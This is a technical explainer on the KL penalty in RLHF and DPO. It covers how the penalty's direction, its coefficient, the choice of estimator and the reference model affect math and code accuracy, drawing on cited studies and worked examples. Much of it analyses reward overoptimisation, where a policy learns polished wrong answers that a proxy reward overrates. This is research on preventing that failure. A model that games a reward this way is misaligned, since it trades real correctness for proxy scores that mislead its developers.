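The KL penalty applies only to the training prompts, so it only indirectly protects skills that those prompts don't cover. It may still slow the forgetting of those skills, because smaller changes in behaviour often go with smaller changes in the weights. The later discussion of checkable answers covers how well low drift predicts low forgetting.

On each prompt, the penalty also covers only answers that the policy itself gives, because of the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty for dropping a good answer is therefore fairly small. If the policy in the example stops giving correct answers altogether, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.92 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is infinite, because the reference policy often gives answers that the policy never would.

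The penalty also doesn't distinguish a change of style from a change of result. Suppose the reference policy ends one answer in a thousand with a particular friendly sentence. A policy that always adds this harmless sentence incurs 6.9 nats of KL, while one that always makes a mistake the reference policy made 40% of the time incurs 0.92. Gao and colleagues make the general point that some changes increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, and that a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little KL.

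### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The scores in the 60% example never exceed 1.5, whereas Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study reward models that occasionally make enormous errors. They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

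If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL. Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises this probability to 10/t adds at least 10 to its average reward. With t = 1,000, it gives these high-scoring answers 1% of the time, and its KL is about 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it gives them only once in 100,000 answers, and its KL is about 0.00015 nats. With a light tail, where the reference policy scores above t with probability exp(−t), raising the probability to 10/t takes about 10 nats however large t becomes.

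This failure harms accuracy less than the paper's title suggests. A policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy gives nearly the same answers, so its accuracy hardly changes. However, a high reward at a low KL is not reliable evidence of real improvement. Kwa and colleagues also expect trouble at larger KL values. They argue that if a developer holds the KL at a fixed target, a policy that already earns huge rewards from rare errors can gain more by making those errors worse than by keeping its ordinary answers good. They think its average quality would probably end up near the reference policy's.

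Two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were tested for heavy-tailed scores on random strings of tokens and, for the larger one, text written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also found no efficient exploit. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. These tests measured the scores and not the errors in them, although light-tailed scores usually imply light-tailed errors. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail problem entirely.

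RLHF with a KL penalty can still reduce mathematical accuracy when reward errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and if quality has no upper bound. But correctness has an upper bound, and in the 60% example the errors depend completely on quality, because only wrong answers receive the undeserved score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. Bounded errors that favour wrong solutions are enough to cause the accuracy losses in the table.

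### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β grows when the measured KL is above the target, which pulls the policy back toward the reference model, and shrinks when the KL is below the target. The clip limits each change to 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The summarisation tasks used fixed values of β instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

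A controller adjusts β to reach a chosen KL, so the scale of the reward no longer matters. It doesn't control how the policy changes to reach that KL. With a target of 0.12 nats, the 60% example would settle at β = 0.5 and an accuracy of 36%.

The correction can also come late because β changes slowly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports PPO runs with an adaptive controller and an initial coefficient of 0.05. Partway through training, the reward began to fall because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher KL. Lambert notes that developers have since gone back to a small fixed β, and that many recipes with checkable answers use no penalty.

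### Three estimators and two places to put them

The sampled log-ratio described earlier, known as k1, is one of three common formulas for estimating the KL. All three use the ratio δ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). The table applies them to the example at β = 0.5, after accuracy has fallen to 36%.

| Estimator | Formula | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log δ | −0.52 | 0.48 | 0.121 |
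| k2 | ½ (log δ)² | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.122 |
| k3 | δ − 1 − log δ | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.121 |

The true KL is 0.121 nats. The k1 estimator is correct on average, but its individual values vary widely and can be negative. The k3 estimator is also correct on average here, is never negative, and varies less as long as the two policies are close. This made k3 look like the better choice, and GRPO adopted it.

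PPO traditionally subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number attached to the sampled answer. GRPO instead adds the estimate to the training loss and differentiates its formula. Changing the policy also changes which answers it samples, but ordinary automatic differentiation ignores this effect. With GRPO's method, an estimator can therefore give the right KL and still push the policy in the wrong direction.

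*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods by calculating the number that multiplies each answer's update. A positive number lowers the answer's probability, and a negative number raises it. Since probabilities add up to 1, only the difference between the numbers for the two kinds of answer matters in the example. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tests four of the combinations in training, and the last column gives the results.

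| Estimator and place | Push on correct answer | Push on wrong answer | Difference | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.52 | 0.48 | 1.00 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | −0.52 | 0.48 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss | −0.69 | 0.38 | 1.07 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.07 | Partial or complete collapse |

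The first row is the correct gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss matches it on average, provided the answers come from the current policy. With k1 in the loss, every answer gets the same push, so the effects cancel on average, leaving only noise and no penalty even though the developer has set a β. In the example, k3 in the reward is worse than no penalty because it pushes the policy slightly further from the reference. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to this method's large bias and variance.

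The error from using k3 in the loss is harder to judge. For an answer that the policy gives 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, the correct push is 6.9, but k3 gives just under 1. It therefore does much less to hold back a polished wrong answer that has become dominant. For an answer that has become 1,000 times rarer, the correct push is −6.9, but k3 gives −999, which can make training unstable on the rare occasions the policy samples one.

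Shah and colleagues show that using k3 in the loss approximately follows the gradient of the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), token by token. This divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of a correct answer that the reference model can give approaches zero. The gradient is wrong for the stated objective, but it would protect the correct answer a little better in this example. If each answer were a single token, training with k3 in the loss at β = 0.1 would settle at an accuracy of 11% instead of 1%.

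### Wrong gradients and reasoning scores

The models in both papers were trained mainly on math problems with checkable rewards, much as in the example with the scores swapped, where the reward is correct. The results therefore show how each version of the penalty affects learning from a correct reward, but not how much accuracy it would preserve under a chat reward model.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on about 7,300 problems with β = 0.5 and averaged accuracy over several math benchmarks.

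| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| No KL penalty | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 30.9 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.0 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 24.1 |

The scores for k1 in the loss are almost the same as those without a penalty, as the theory predicts. But the method did some harm late in the larger model's training, when KL rose above its level in the run with no penalty. The two methods that did restrain the policy lost much of the improvement, because the reward was right and they held the policy close to a reference model that scores 19%.

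Shah and colleagues used smaller penalties and found a clearer advantage for the correct gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH training set. At β = 0.05, both models scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Qwen's scores were 6% higher on two math tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's scores were 16% higher in math and 4% higher in science. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 53% accuracy would count as 6%.

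The two papers seem to disagree, since k2 in the loss should behave like k1 in the reward, yet k2 scored slightly below k3 in Liu and colleagues' tests. The tenfold difference in β may explain this, because a method that restrains the policy less can score higher when the penalty is strong and the reward is correct. Another possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' proof treats a whole response as one action. Training code usually works token by token, and the two methods are then no longer exactly equivalent.

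Shah and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on code by having it predict a program's output from its input or the reverse. At β = 0.1, training without a penalty worked best, while k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward tended to lower the scores. The penalty was more useful when training was asynchronous, meaning the policy learned from answers sampled by older versions of itself. Runs without a penalty then became unstable on arithmetic puzzles and MATH problems, while k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable.

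## How does the size of the KL coefficient change math and code scores?

Developers usually choose the KL coefficient β by trying several values and keeping the one with the best overall results. Few publish math or code scores for every value they tried, so the evidence on how β affects these skills comes from a handful of experiments.

### The Tülu 2 sweep

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) reports the most useful sweep of the KL coefficient, β. The team used PPO to train Tülu 2 13B, a chat model based on Llama 2. They trained two reward models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of answers to general prompts, with preferences supplied by GPT-4. They tried β values of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05.

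With the 13B reward model, average performance across 11 benchmarks dropped sharply as the KL coefficient β shrank. With the 70B reward model, the penalty could be weaker, and the policy scored higher at a smaller β than the policy trained with the 13B model did. The team chose a β of 0.05 for the 13B reward model and 0.0325 for the 70B model.

Two of the benchmarks in the average conflict. AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers, was best at the lowest β, while GSM8K accuracy fell. Ivison and colleagues point out that the reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder against them helps on a test that GPT-4 judges. A developer who tuned β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have picked the value that was worst for math. The sweep has no separate curve for code.

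PPO raised GSM8K accuracy from the SFT model's 46.0% to 53.0% at β = 0.05, before accuracy fell at smaller β. The earlier example with two kinds of answer cannot produce a rise followed by a fall, because lowering β always moves its accuracy in the same direction, but an example with three kinds can. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 50% of the time, a plain wrong answer 45% of the time and a polished wrong answer 5% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0 and 1.5. The table gives the results under the best possible policy, π*. The last column repeats the calculation with a better reward model, which scores the polished wrong answer only 1.1.

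| β | Accuracy | Average proxy reward | Accuracy with the better reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0.58 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.71 | 61% |
| 1 | 67% | 0.83 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 1.01 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 1.20 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 1.47 | 79% |

At first, weakening the penalty mostly replaces plain wrong answers with correct ones. Once the plain wrong answers are nearly gone, weakening it further replaces correct answers with polished wrong ones. The proxy reward keeps rising in both phases. With the better reward model, accuracy peaks higher and at a smaller β, much as the 70B reward model did well with a weaker penalty.

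Ivison and colleagues attribute the 70B reward model's tolerance to larger reward models being harder to overoptimise, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found. The scale of its scores could also explain some of the apparent robustness. The team passed raw reward scores to PPO without rescaling them, and they note that reward models trained in different ways can have very different output ranges. If the 70B model's scores were closer together, the same β would have restrained its policy more. The sweep cannot separate the two explanations.

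### A better reward model or a tighter penalty?

A tighter KL penalty also limits the gains from training, so a better reward model is the more attractive fix if it can raise math accuracy without lowering chat quality. Ivison and colleagues tested this by varying the reward model's size and training data. They trained their "Mix" reward models on about 260,000 pairs from six datasets, including UltraFeedback, programming answers from Stack Exchange and a small set of math solutions.

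In the table, the coding score is the average of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests. A problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts passes. The last column comes from best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

| Reward model | GSM8K after PPO | Coding after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | GSM8K, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 46.0 | 45.1 | 5.0 | – |
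| 13B UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 47.7 | 26.1 | 60.5 |
| 70B UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 47.3 | 26.7 | 67.0 |
| 13B Mix | 51.0 | 46.8 | 25.7 | 60.5 |
| 70B Mix | 51.5 | 46.1 | 31.6 | 67.5 |

All four policies beat the SFT model on math, code and chat, so PPO with a chat reward model does not have to reduce accuracy. The larger UltraFeedback reward model raised the GSM8K score by five points without lowering the AlpacaEval 2 score, and it had almost no effect on code. Tightening the KL penalty with the smaller reward model would probably not raise GSM8K that much without hurting AlpacaEval 2.

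Some of those five points may come from β, since the 70B runs used 0.0325 and the 13B runs 0.05. The test set also seems to have been small. Every GSM8K score in the paper's tables is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be with a subset of 200 problems. If so, the difference between 53.0 and 58.0 is ten problems, and each score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points.

Training the reward model on a wider mix of data did not help math. The 13B Mix reward model scored 79.8 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, while the 13B UltraFeedback model scored 61.0. But the policy trained with the Mix model scored two points lower on GSM8K. The 70B Mix model was the best of the four reward models at picking correct GSM8K answers from 16 samples, but the policy trained against it with PPO reached only 51.5% accuracy, though it had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score.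 The reward models' test scores therefore did not predict math accuracy after training.

One reason for the gap is that the two methods use the reward model on different prompts. Best-of-16 applies it directly to GSM8K problems, whereas PPO trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so any gain had to carry over to GSM8K. When Ivison and colleagues trained on 20,000 prompts from one source at a time, accuracy reached as much as 62% with the 70B reward models and problems from GSM8K's training set, even though the reward came from preference models without access to the correct answers. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with math prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, possibly because it could not judge prompts unlike those it was trained on.

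Adding math and code prompts can also sharply lower scores. The team mixed them with UltraFeedback prompts to train a different policy, based on Llama 3 8B, with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model. The policy's average on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 58.6 before PPO to 40.6, and its coding score fell from 56.4 to 48.2. With UltraFeedback prompts alone, the same reward model had produced 60.8 and 55.0. Tülu 2 13B had no such drop on the mixed prompts, so the cause may be specific to that run, but it isn't safe to assume that math prompts protect math accuracy when a chat reward model scores the answers.

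The choice of preference data can change coding scores substantially even when β stays the same. Ivison and colleagues used DPO at β = 0.01 to train Tülu 2 13B on 14 preference datasets. Coding scores ranged from 37.7 with votes collected from Chatbot Arena in 2024 to 46.6 with a set of step-by-step math solutions, compared with 45.1 for the SFT model. In a separate comparison on five datasets, PPO's coding scores stayed between 45.6 and 47.7, while DPO's fell as low as 39.0. PPO-trained models were also more likely to reason step by step without being shown how, which Ivison and colleagues suggest may explain some of their gains in reasoning.

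### DPO on Qwen and Llama

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar conflict between benchmark and chat scores for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat trained with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs. A larger β raised the model's benchmark average but lowered its scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 also grades.

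The trade-off did not hold at very small values of β. At β = 0.001, the model scored 6.25 on MT-Bench, down from 6.97 before preference training and below the 7.18 it reached at β = 0.1. These differences are much larger than the test's grading noise of about 0.05. Weakening the penalty too far can therefore reduce chat ability instead of improving it.

The benchmark average gives equal weight to seven categories, so math and code make up two-sevenths of it. A rise in the average could come entirely from the other five, such as reading comprehension or function calling. Lu and colleagues do report math and code separately for β = 0.1 and for the best value from a search between 0.00001 and 1. They don't state what that value was, so readers can't tell from the comparison whether a tighter or looser penalty caused the differences.

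| Model | Math: before / β = 0.1 / tuned β | Code: before / β = 0.1 / tuned β |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 37.3 / 37.8 / 37.5 | 7.8 / 8.4 / 8.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 65.5 / 69.3 / 67.4 | 23.0 / 22.1 / 23.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.8 / 68.3 / 70.2 | 39.5 / 39.3 / 38.5 |

At β = 0.1, none of the three models lost math accuracy, and none lost as much as a point on code. Of the two larger models, tuning β lowered math scores and raised code scores for Qwen1.5-7B but did the reverse for Llama, so these results don't give a general rule.

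The recovery in Qwen1.5-7B's code average looks less reassuring test by test. Its MBPP score fell from 32.2% to 28.6% at β = 0.1 and recovered only to 28.8% with the tuned β. Most of the recovery came from CodeApex, a bilingual programming test, where the score rose from 22.3% to 24.6%. Its GSM8K score was 56.4% before training, 58.8% at β = 0.1 and 56.2% with the tuned β. Differences of two or three points are close to the sampling error of these tests, so they are weak grounds for choosing one β over another.

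### Few recent sweeps measure math or code

Few KL sweeps from 2025 and 2026 use a chat reward model and report math or code scores. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varies the KL coefficient but tests only summarisation and dialogue, on 1-billion-parameter models. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier tested a hundredfold increase in the coefficient, but they measured reading comprehension. Shah and colleagues reported math scores at several values, but they used rewards that check the answer, not a chat reward model.

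The closest recent match is a DPO experiment in *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a general reward model to score several answers to each prompt, then trained the policy to prefer a group of high-scoring answers over a group of low-scoring ones. Gemma 3 4B averaged 19.5 on four math tests before this training and about 19 to 23 after it, across β values of 2, 5, 10 and 15.

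All of those runs included an extra loss term that keeps the preferred answers likely. Without that term, at β = 2, the math average fell to between 3.3 and 7.6. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between preferred and rejected answers, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected ones fall faster. The extra term prevents this, and in these runs it mattered much more for math than β did. Leng and colleagues also used math validation scores to help choose which checkpoint to report, so the math scores look more stable across β than they would in a run tuned for chat.

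The main results show that code accuracy has to be measured separately from math accuracy. With one variant of the method, Olmo 3 7B's math average rose from 32.0 to 52.6, but its HumanEval+ score fell from 73.9% to 65.9%. Other variants reached similar math scores with almost no loss on HumanEval+.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a denser sweep, with 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. After DPO, Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy peaked at β = 0.02. On a separate set of three arithmetic questions, how much more probability the model assigned to the right answer than to a wrong one hardly changed across the range. The evidence is weak because each run lasted 200 steps with four pairs per step, the paper doesn't name the preference data, and one GSM8K run scored zero, which Pollanen treated as missing data.

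Pollanen also describes a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, whereas most work on DPO describes it as a tighter hold on the reference policy. Both descriptions have some basis. DPO scales each pair's gradient by β · σ(−βm), where m is the preferred answer's policy-to-reference log-probability ratio minus the rejected answer's. At the start m is zero, so the scale is β/2 and grows with β. Later, a larger β makes the gradient fade at a smaller m. The first effect may matter more in a short run.

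### Why β values do not transfer between papers

The KL coefficient β ranges from 0.00001 to 15 in these experiments, but a β of 2 in one paper may restrain the policy less than a β of 0.05 in another. The most obvious reason is that reward scales differ between papers, and the reward r and β affect the optimal policy only through their ratio, r/β.

Training code handles the scale of the rewards in different ways. Ivison and colleagues compared five PPO implementations, including their own, and found that three of the five normalised the rewards and only one adjusted β during training. Their own code also replaced the score of any answer cut off at the length limit with a large negative number, such as −10. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) found that whitening the rewards, which rescales them to a standard spread, improved their PPO runs. A β copied from code that normalises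 rewards into code that uses raw scores can be far too strong or too weak.

The effect of β also depends on answer length. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model usually gives one score at the end of an answer, while the KL penalty applies to every token. Suppose the policy drifts from the reference by an average of 0.02 nats per token. A 100-token reply then accumulates 2 nats and a 1,000-token solution 20 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalties are 0.1 and 1.0, but the reward model's score does not automatically grow with length. The same β therefore constrains a long math solution more than a short chat reply. Ziegler and colleagues trained on continuations of 24 tokens, while Ivison and colleagues allowed 1,024, so similar coefficients would constrain the two projects' policies differently.

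The β values in *GroupDPO* are large, from 2 to 15, because Leng and colleagues divide each answer's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens before multiplying by β. For a 300-token answer, this range corresponds to about 0.007 to 0.05 in ordinary DPO, which includes the 0.01 used for Tülu 2. For a 30-token answer, it corresponds to about 0.07 to 0.5.

Training time matters because β describes where training would eventually settle, and many runs stop long before that. In DPO, the policy's implied probability of preferring the chosen response reaches 90% when βm is about 2.2, which requires a gap m of 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01. If a run ends before the gap reaches 22 nats, the number of steps and the learning rate may limit drift more than β does. Pollanen's runs used 800 pairs each, while the Tülu 2 DPO runs on UltraFeedback made three passes over about 61,000 pairs.

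PPO has the same problem. Ivison and colleagues normally made one pass over their prompts, but extended one run with the 70B reward model to three passes. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, while the GSM8K score peaked at the end of the first pass. A β large enough to protect math accuracy for one pass may be too small for three, even with the same model, reward and prompts.

Some papers apply the coefficient to a different divergence. In Mukobi and colleagues' main method, it multiplies KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse of the usual direction. They swept the coefficient from 0 to 0.5 and found that 0.35 kept answers about as varied as the original model's and reduced reward only slightly. This result is little help in predicting the effect of 0.35 in PPO.

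Developers can remove some of these differences by dividing β by the spread of the reward model's scores on SFT answers, and by reporting KL per complete answer on math and code prompts. But the best β still depends on which wrong answers the reward model overrates. In the three-answer example, changing only the score of one kind of wrong answer, from 1.5 to 1.1, moved the best β in the table from 0.5 to 0.25. Developers therefore need to sweep β again for each new reward model, scoring math and code separately at each value.

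## Which model should the policy be held close to?

The penalty can only pull the policy back towards the reference policy's accuracy, however well a developer tunes β. In the earlier two-answer example, polished wrong answers score half a point more than correct ones. At β = 5, references that are right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time leave the policy right 28%, 58% and 89% of the time, respectively. At β = 0.5, the same references leave it right 14%, 36% and 77% of the time. A good reference with a loose penalty can therefore leave the policy more accurate than a weak reference with a tight one. When the reward is correct, a weak reference holds accuracy down, as it did in the earlier Qwen2.5-Math runs.

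Most developers use the frozen SFT model as the reference because it is already available, the policy starts at zero KL from it, and the chat reward has not influenced it. However, another available model may be more accurate at math and code.

### Borrowing a stronger reference

The reference in DPO's loss can be a different model from the one that training starts from. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) compared references by training two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback. They measured chat quality by AlpacaEval 2 score, corrected for answer length. The table gives the best score for each reference and the β that produced it.

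| Reference | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The SFT model itself | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 10.46 (β = 0.02) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 (β = 1) | 7.85 (β = 1) |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 (β = 0.01) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

Llama 3 70B scores 34.40 on its own, by far the highest of the models here, but it was a worse reference for Mistral 7B than Mistral 7B itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model being trained. Mistral 7B did best with a reference built on the same base model, and Tülu 2, which is built on Llama 2, did best with a Llama model. Four pairings are weak evidence for a general rule, but the failures were severe. With the Mistral reference, Tülu 2 degenerated at every β of 0.1 or below.

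The best β was much larger with a suitable strong reference, as expected if staying close to the reference improves the policy. But Mistral 7B still scored slightly below its reference's 20.55, so a developer who already had that reference could have used it instead.

These are all chat scores, and a stronger reference may not protect mathematics in the same way. DPO uses the reference only on the chosen and rejected answers in its dataset, so if no pair involves algebra, the reference's skill at algebra makes no difference. In PPO, the policy is compared with the reference on every answer it samples, so a stronger reference can at least help on every training prompt.

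*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what DPO can miss. A reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The dataset has a single pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that never gives the second answer but gives the unseen third answer 90% of the time fits the data perfectly. PPO's optimal policy never gives the third answer, because the reference model never does.

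Something similar may have happened when Xu and colleagues used DPO to train CodeLlama 34B on existing correct and incorrect programs from CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The SFT model had solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could submit ten programs chosen from 1,000 samples. After one epoch of DPO, it solved none and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments of code, even though training used the reference model throughout.

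### Pretrained and instruction-tuned starting models

DPO usually uses the starting model as the reference, so the choice of starting model also determines which model the policy is held close to. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote its own training pairs, in which the chosen program passed its tests and the rejected one failed. They gave each model an extra round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen programs, then applied either DPO or BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several samples.

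In the correctness tests, the instruction-tuned models lost accuracy in 47.4% of cases. The pretrained models gained accuracy in 67.1% of cases, so they lost accuracy in at most 32.9%. The HumanEval scores before training and after DPO show how uneven the results were.

| Model | Pretrained start | Instruction-tuned start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 72.0 → 73.8 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.2 → 53.0 | 61.0 → 56.1 |
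| CodeLlama 7B | 3.0 → 1.8 | 39.0 → 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 33.5 → 34.1 | 66.5 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 46.3 → 43.9 | 72.0 → 73.2 |

Only the Llama 3 scores changed by more than a handful of problems. On this test, DPO lowered two of the five scores from each starting point, pretrained or instruction-tuned, so the difference in the overall counts must come from the other benchmarks and from BoNBoN. The instruction-tuned start also finished higher in every row. It had more accuracy to lose, but its scores stayed ahead even where they fell. On MBPP, however, Llama 3 8B reached 69.0% from the pretrained model and only 63.0% from the instruction-tuned one.

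Some of the losses came from the extra supervised stage before preference training. The tuned Llama 3 dropped from 61.0% to 57.9% on HumanEval during that stage, and Sivapiran and Uddin found that only a quarter of the models that slipped there fully recovered. A developer can check for such a drop before preference training begins. The study is weaker evidence about chat training, because its preference pairs came from running code and so reflected whether the code was correct.

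### Several references at once

A developer may have one model that is good at conversation and another that is good at mathematics. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) works out what happens when the penalty is a weighted average of the KL divergences from several references. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the best possible policy is

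π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref,1(y|x)^w₁ · π_ref,2(y|x)^w₂ · … · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This is the earlier formula with a weighted geometric mean in place of the single reference. Training code can average the log-probabilities that the references assign to each sampled answer, without constructing the combined model. This requires one extra pass per reference.

Suppose the SFT model is right 60% of the time and a math specialist 90%, and each gets half the weight. The geometric means of their probabilities are √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73 for correct answers and √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.20 for wrong ones. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give the combined reference an accuracy of 79%. At β = 0.5, with the reward still favouring wrong answers, the policy ends at 57% accuracy, compared with 36% if the SFT model were the only reference. Using the specialist alone would give 77%, but the penalty would then also pull the policy's conversation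 towards the specialist's.

A geometric mean of the reference models assigns an answer zero probability if any one of them does. Real models rarely assign exactly zero, but a chat model that gives a terse formal proof a very low probability will still lower the proof's combined probability, even if the specialist would have written it. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence replaces the geometric mean with an ordinary weighted average, which keeps any answer that at least one reference supports. The results are purely theoretical and assume a bounded reward, so they don't show how much accuracy a second reference would preserve in practice.

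### When the reference prefers the rejected answer

DPO trains the policy to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference does. If the reference strongly favors the rejected answer, the policy can do this while still favoring the rejected answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction.

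In their example, β is 1 and the reference model's log-probability is 3 nats lower for the chosen answer than for the rejected one, which makes the rejected answer about 20 times as likely. Training has narrowed the policy's gap to 1 nat, so the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely. But the policy has moved 2 nats toward the chosen answer relative to the reference, so DPO gives the pair a weight of only σ(−2) = 0.12. A loss without a reference would give it σ(1) = 0.73.

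The effect depends on β. At β = 0.1, the same gaps would give a weight of 0.45, only slightly below the 0.5 at the start of training, so DPO would keep updating the policy for much longer. But the gaps between two long answers can be far larger than 3 nats.

Stronger reference models help only a little. Yuan and colleagues measured the gap on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 8B, and even the version that had already had preference training gave the rejected answer a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Length probably accounts for part of this, since annotators tend to choose longer answers, which usually have a lower total probability because they contain more tokens.

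Their remedy, HyPO, ignores the reference model on those pairs and keeps it on the rest. It replaces DPO's Δ_policy − Δ_ref with Δ_policy − max(0, Δ_ref), where Δ is a model's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. In one comparison with otherwise identical settings, this raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%.

Whether that is good for mathematics depends on whether the reference or the label is correct when they disagree. Suppose an annotator preferred the polished wrong answer about Beth's cookies, while the SFT model gives the short correct one a higher probability. DPO eases off once it has moved the policy some way towards the wrong answer, but HyPO keeps pushing at full strength until the wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. In this case, DPO's premature satisfaction protects the correct answer.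 Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify label errors in cases where the reference was correct.

The danger did not show up in their tests. They report that HyPO matched or beat its baselines on every check for lost skills, including GSM8K. This may be because UltraFeedback's labels contain too few mathematical errors to do much damage.

### Doing without a reference

Some methods drop the reference altogether. The simplest version replaces DPO's reward, β · log(π/π_ref), with β · log π. Liu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximising the reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over answers. For N possible answers,

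KL(π ‖ uniform) = log N − entropy of π

so the policy does still have a reference of a sort, namely one that considers a correct proof and a string of gibberish equally likely. Such a reference contains no arithmetic at all.

On Mistral 7B, this version scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, while well-tuned DPO scored 16.25 with answers less than half as long. Liu and colleagues traced the extra length to the token that ends an answer. Both methods made that token less likely, but DPO kept a clearer difference between how likely it was in good answers and in bad ones.

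Practical reference-free methods add some other restraint. ORPO adds a term that keeps the preferred answers likely, and SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Whether they beat DPO depends partly on how carefully DPO was tuned. ORPO scored 14.7, better than the 13.42 of an earlier DPO model with β = 0.1 but worse than DPO with β = 0.01. Yuan and colleagues also included β = 0.01 in their search, and SimPO still beat DPO for both Mistral and Llama, for example by 30.7 to 24.3 on AlpacaEval 2 with the Llama 3 8B base model.

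Chat scores don't show whether training with or without a reference model is safer for math. The Gemma 3 4B runs described in the previous section used a reference and still lost most of their math accuracy, until Leng and colleagues added a term much like ORPO's. A DPO reference therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its accuracy, and when a method omits the reference, whatever it uses instead to restrain the policy may matter more than the omission.

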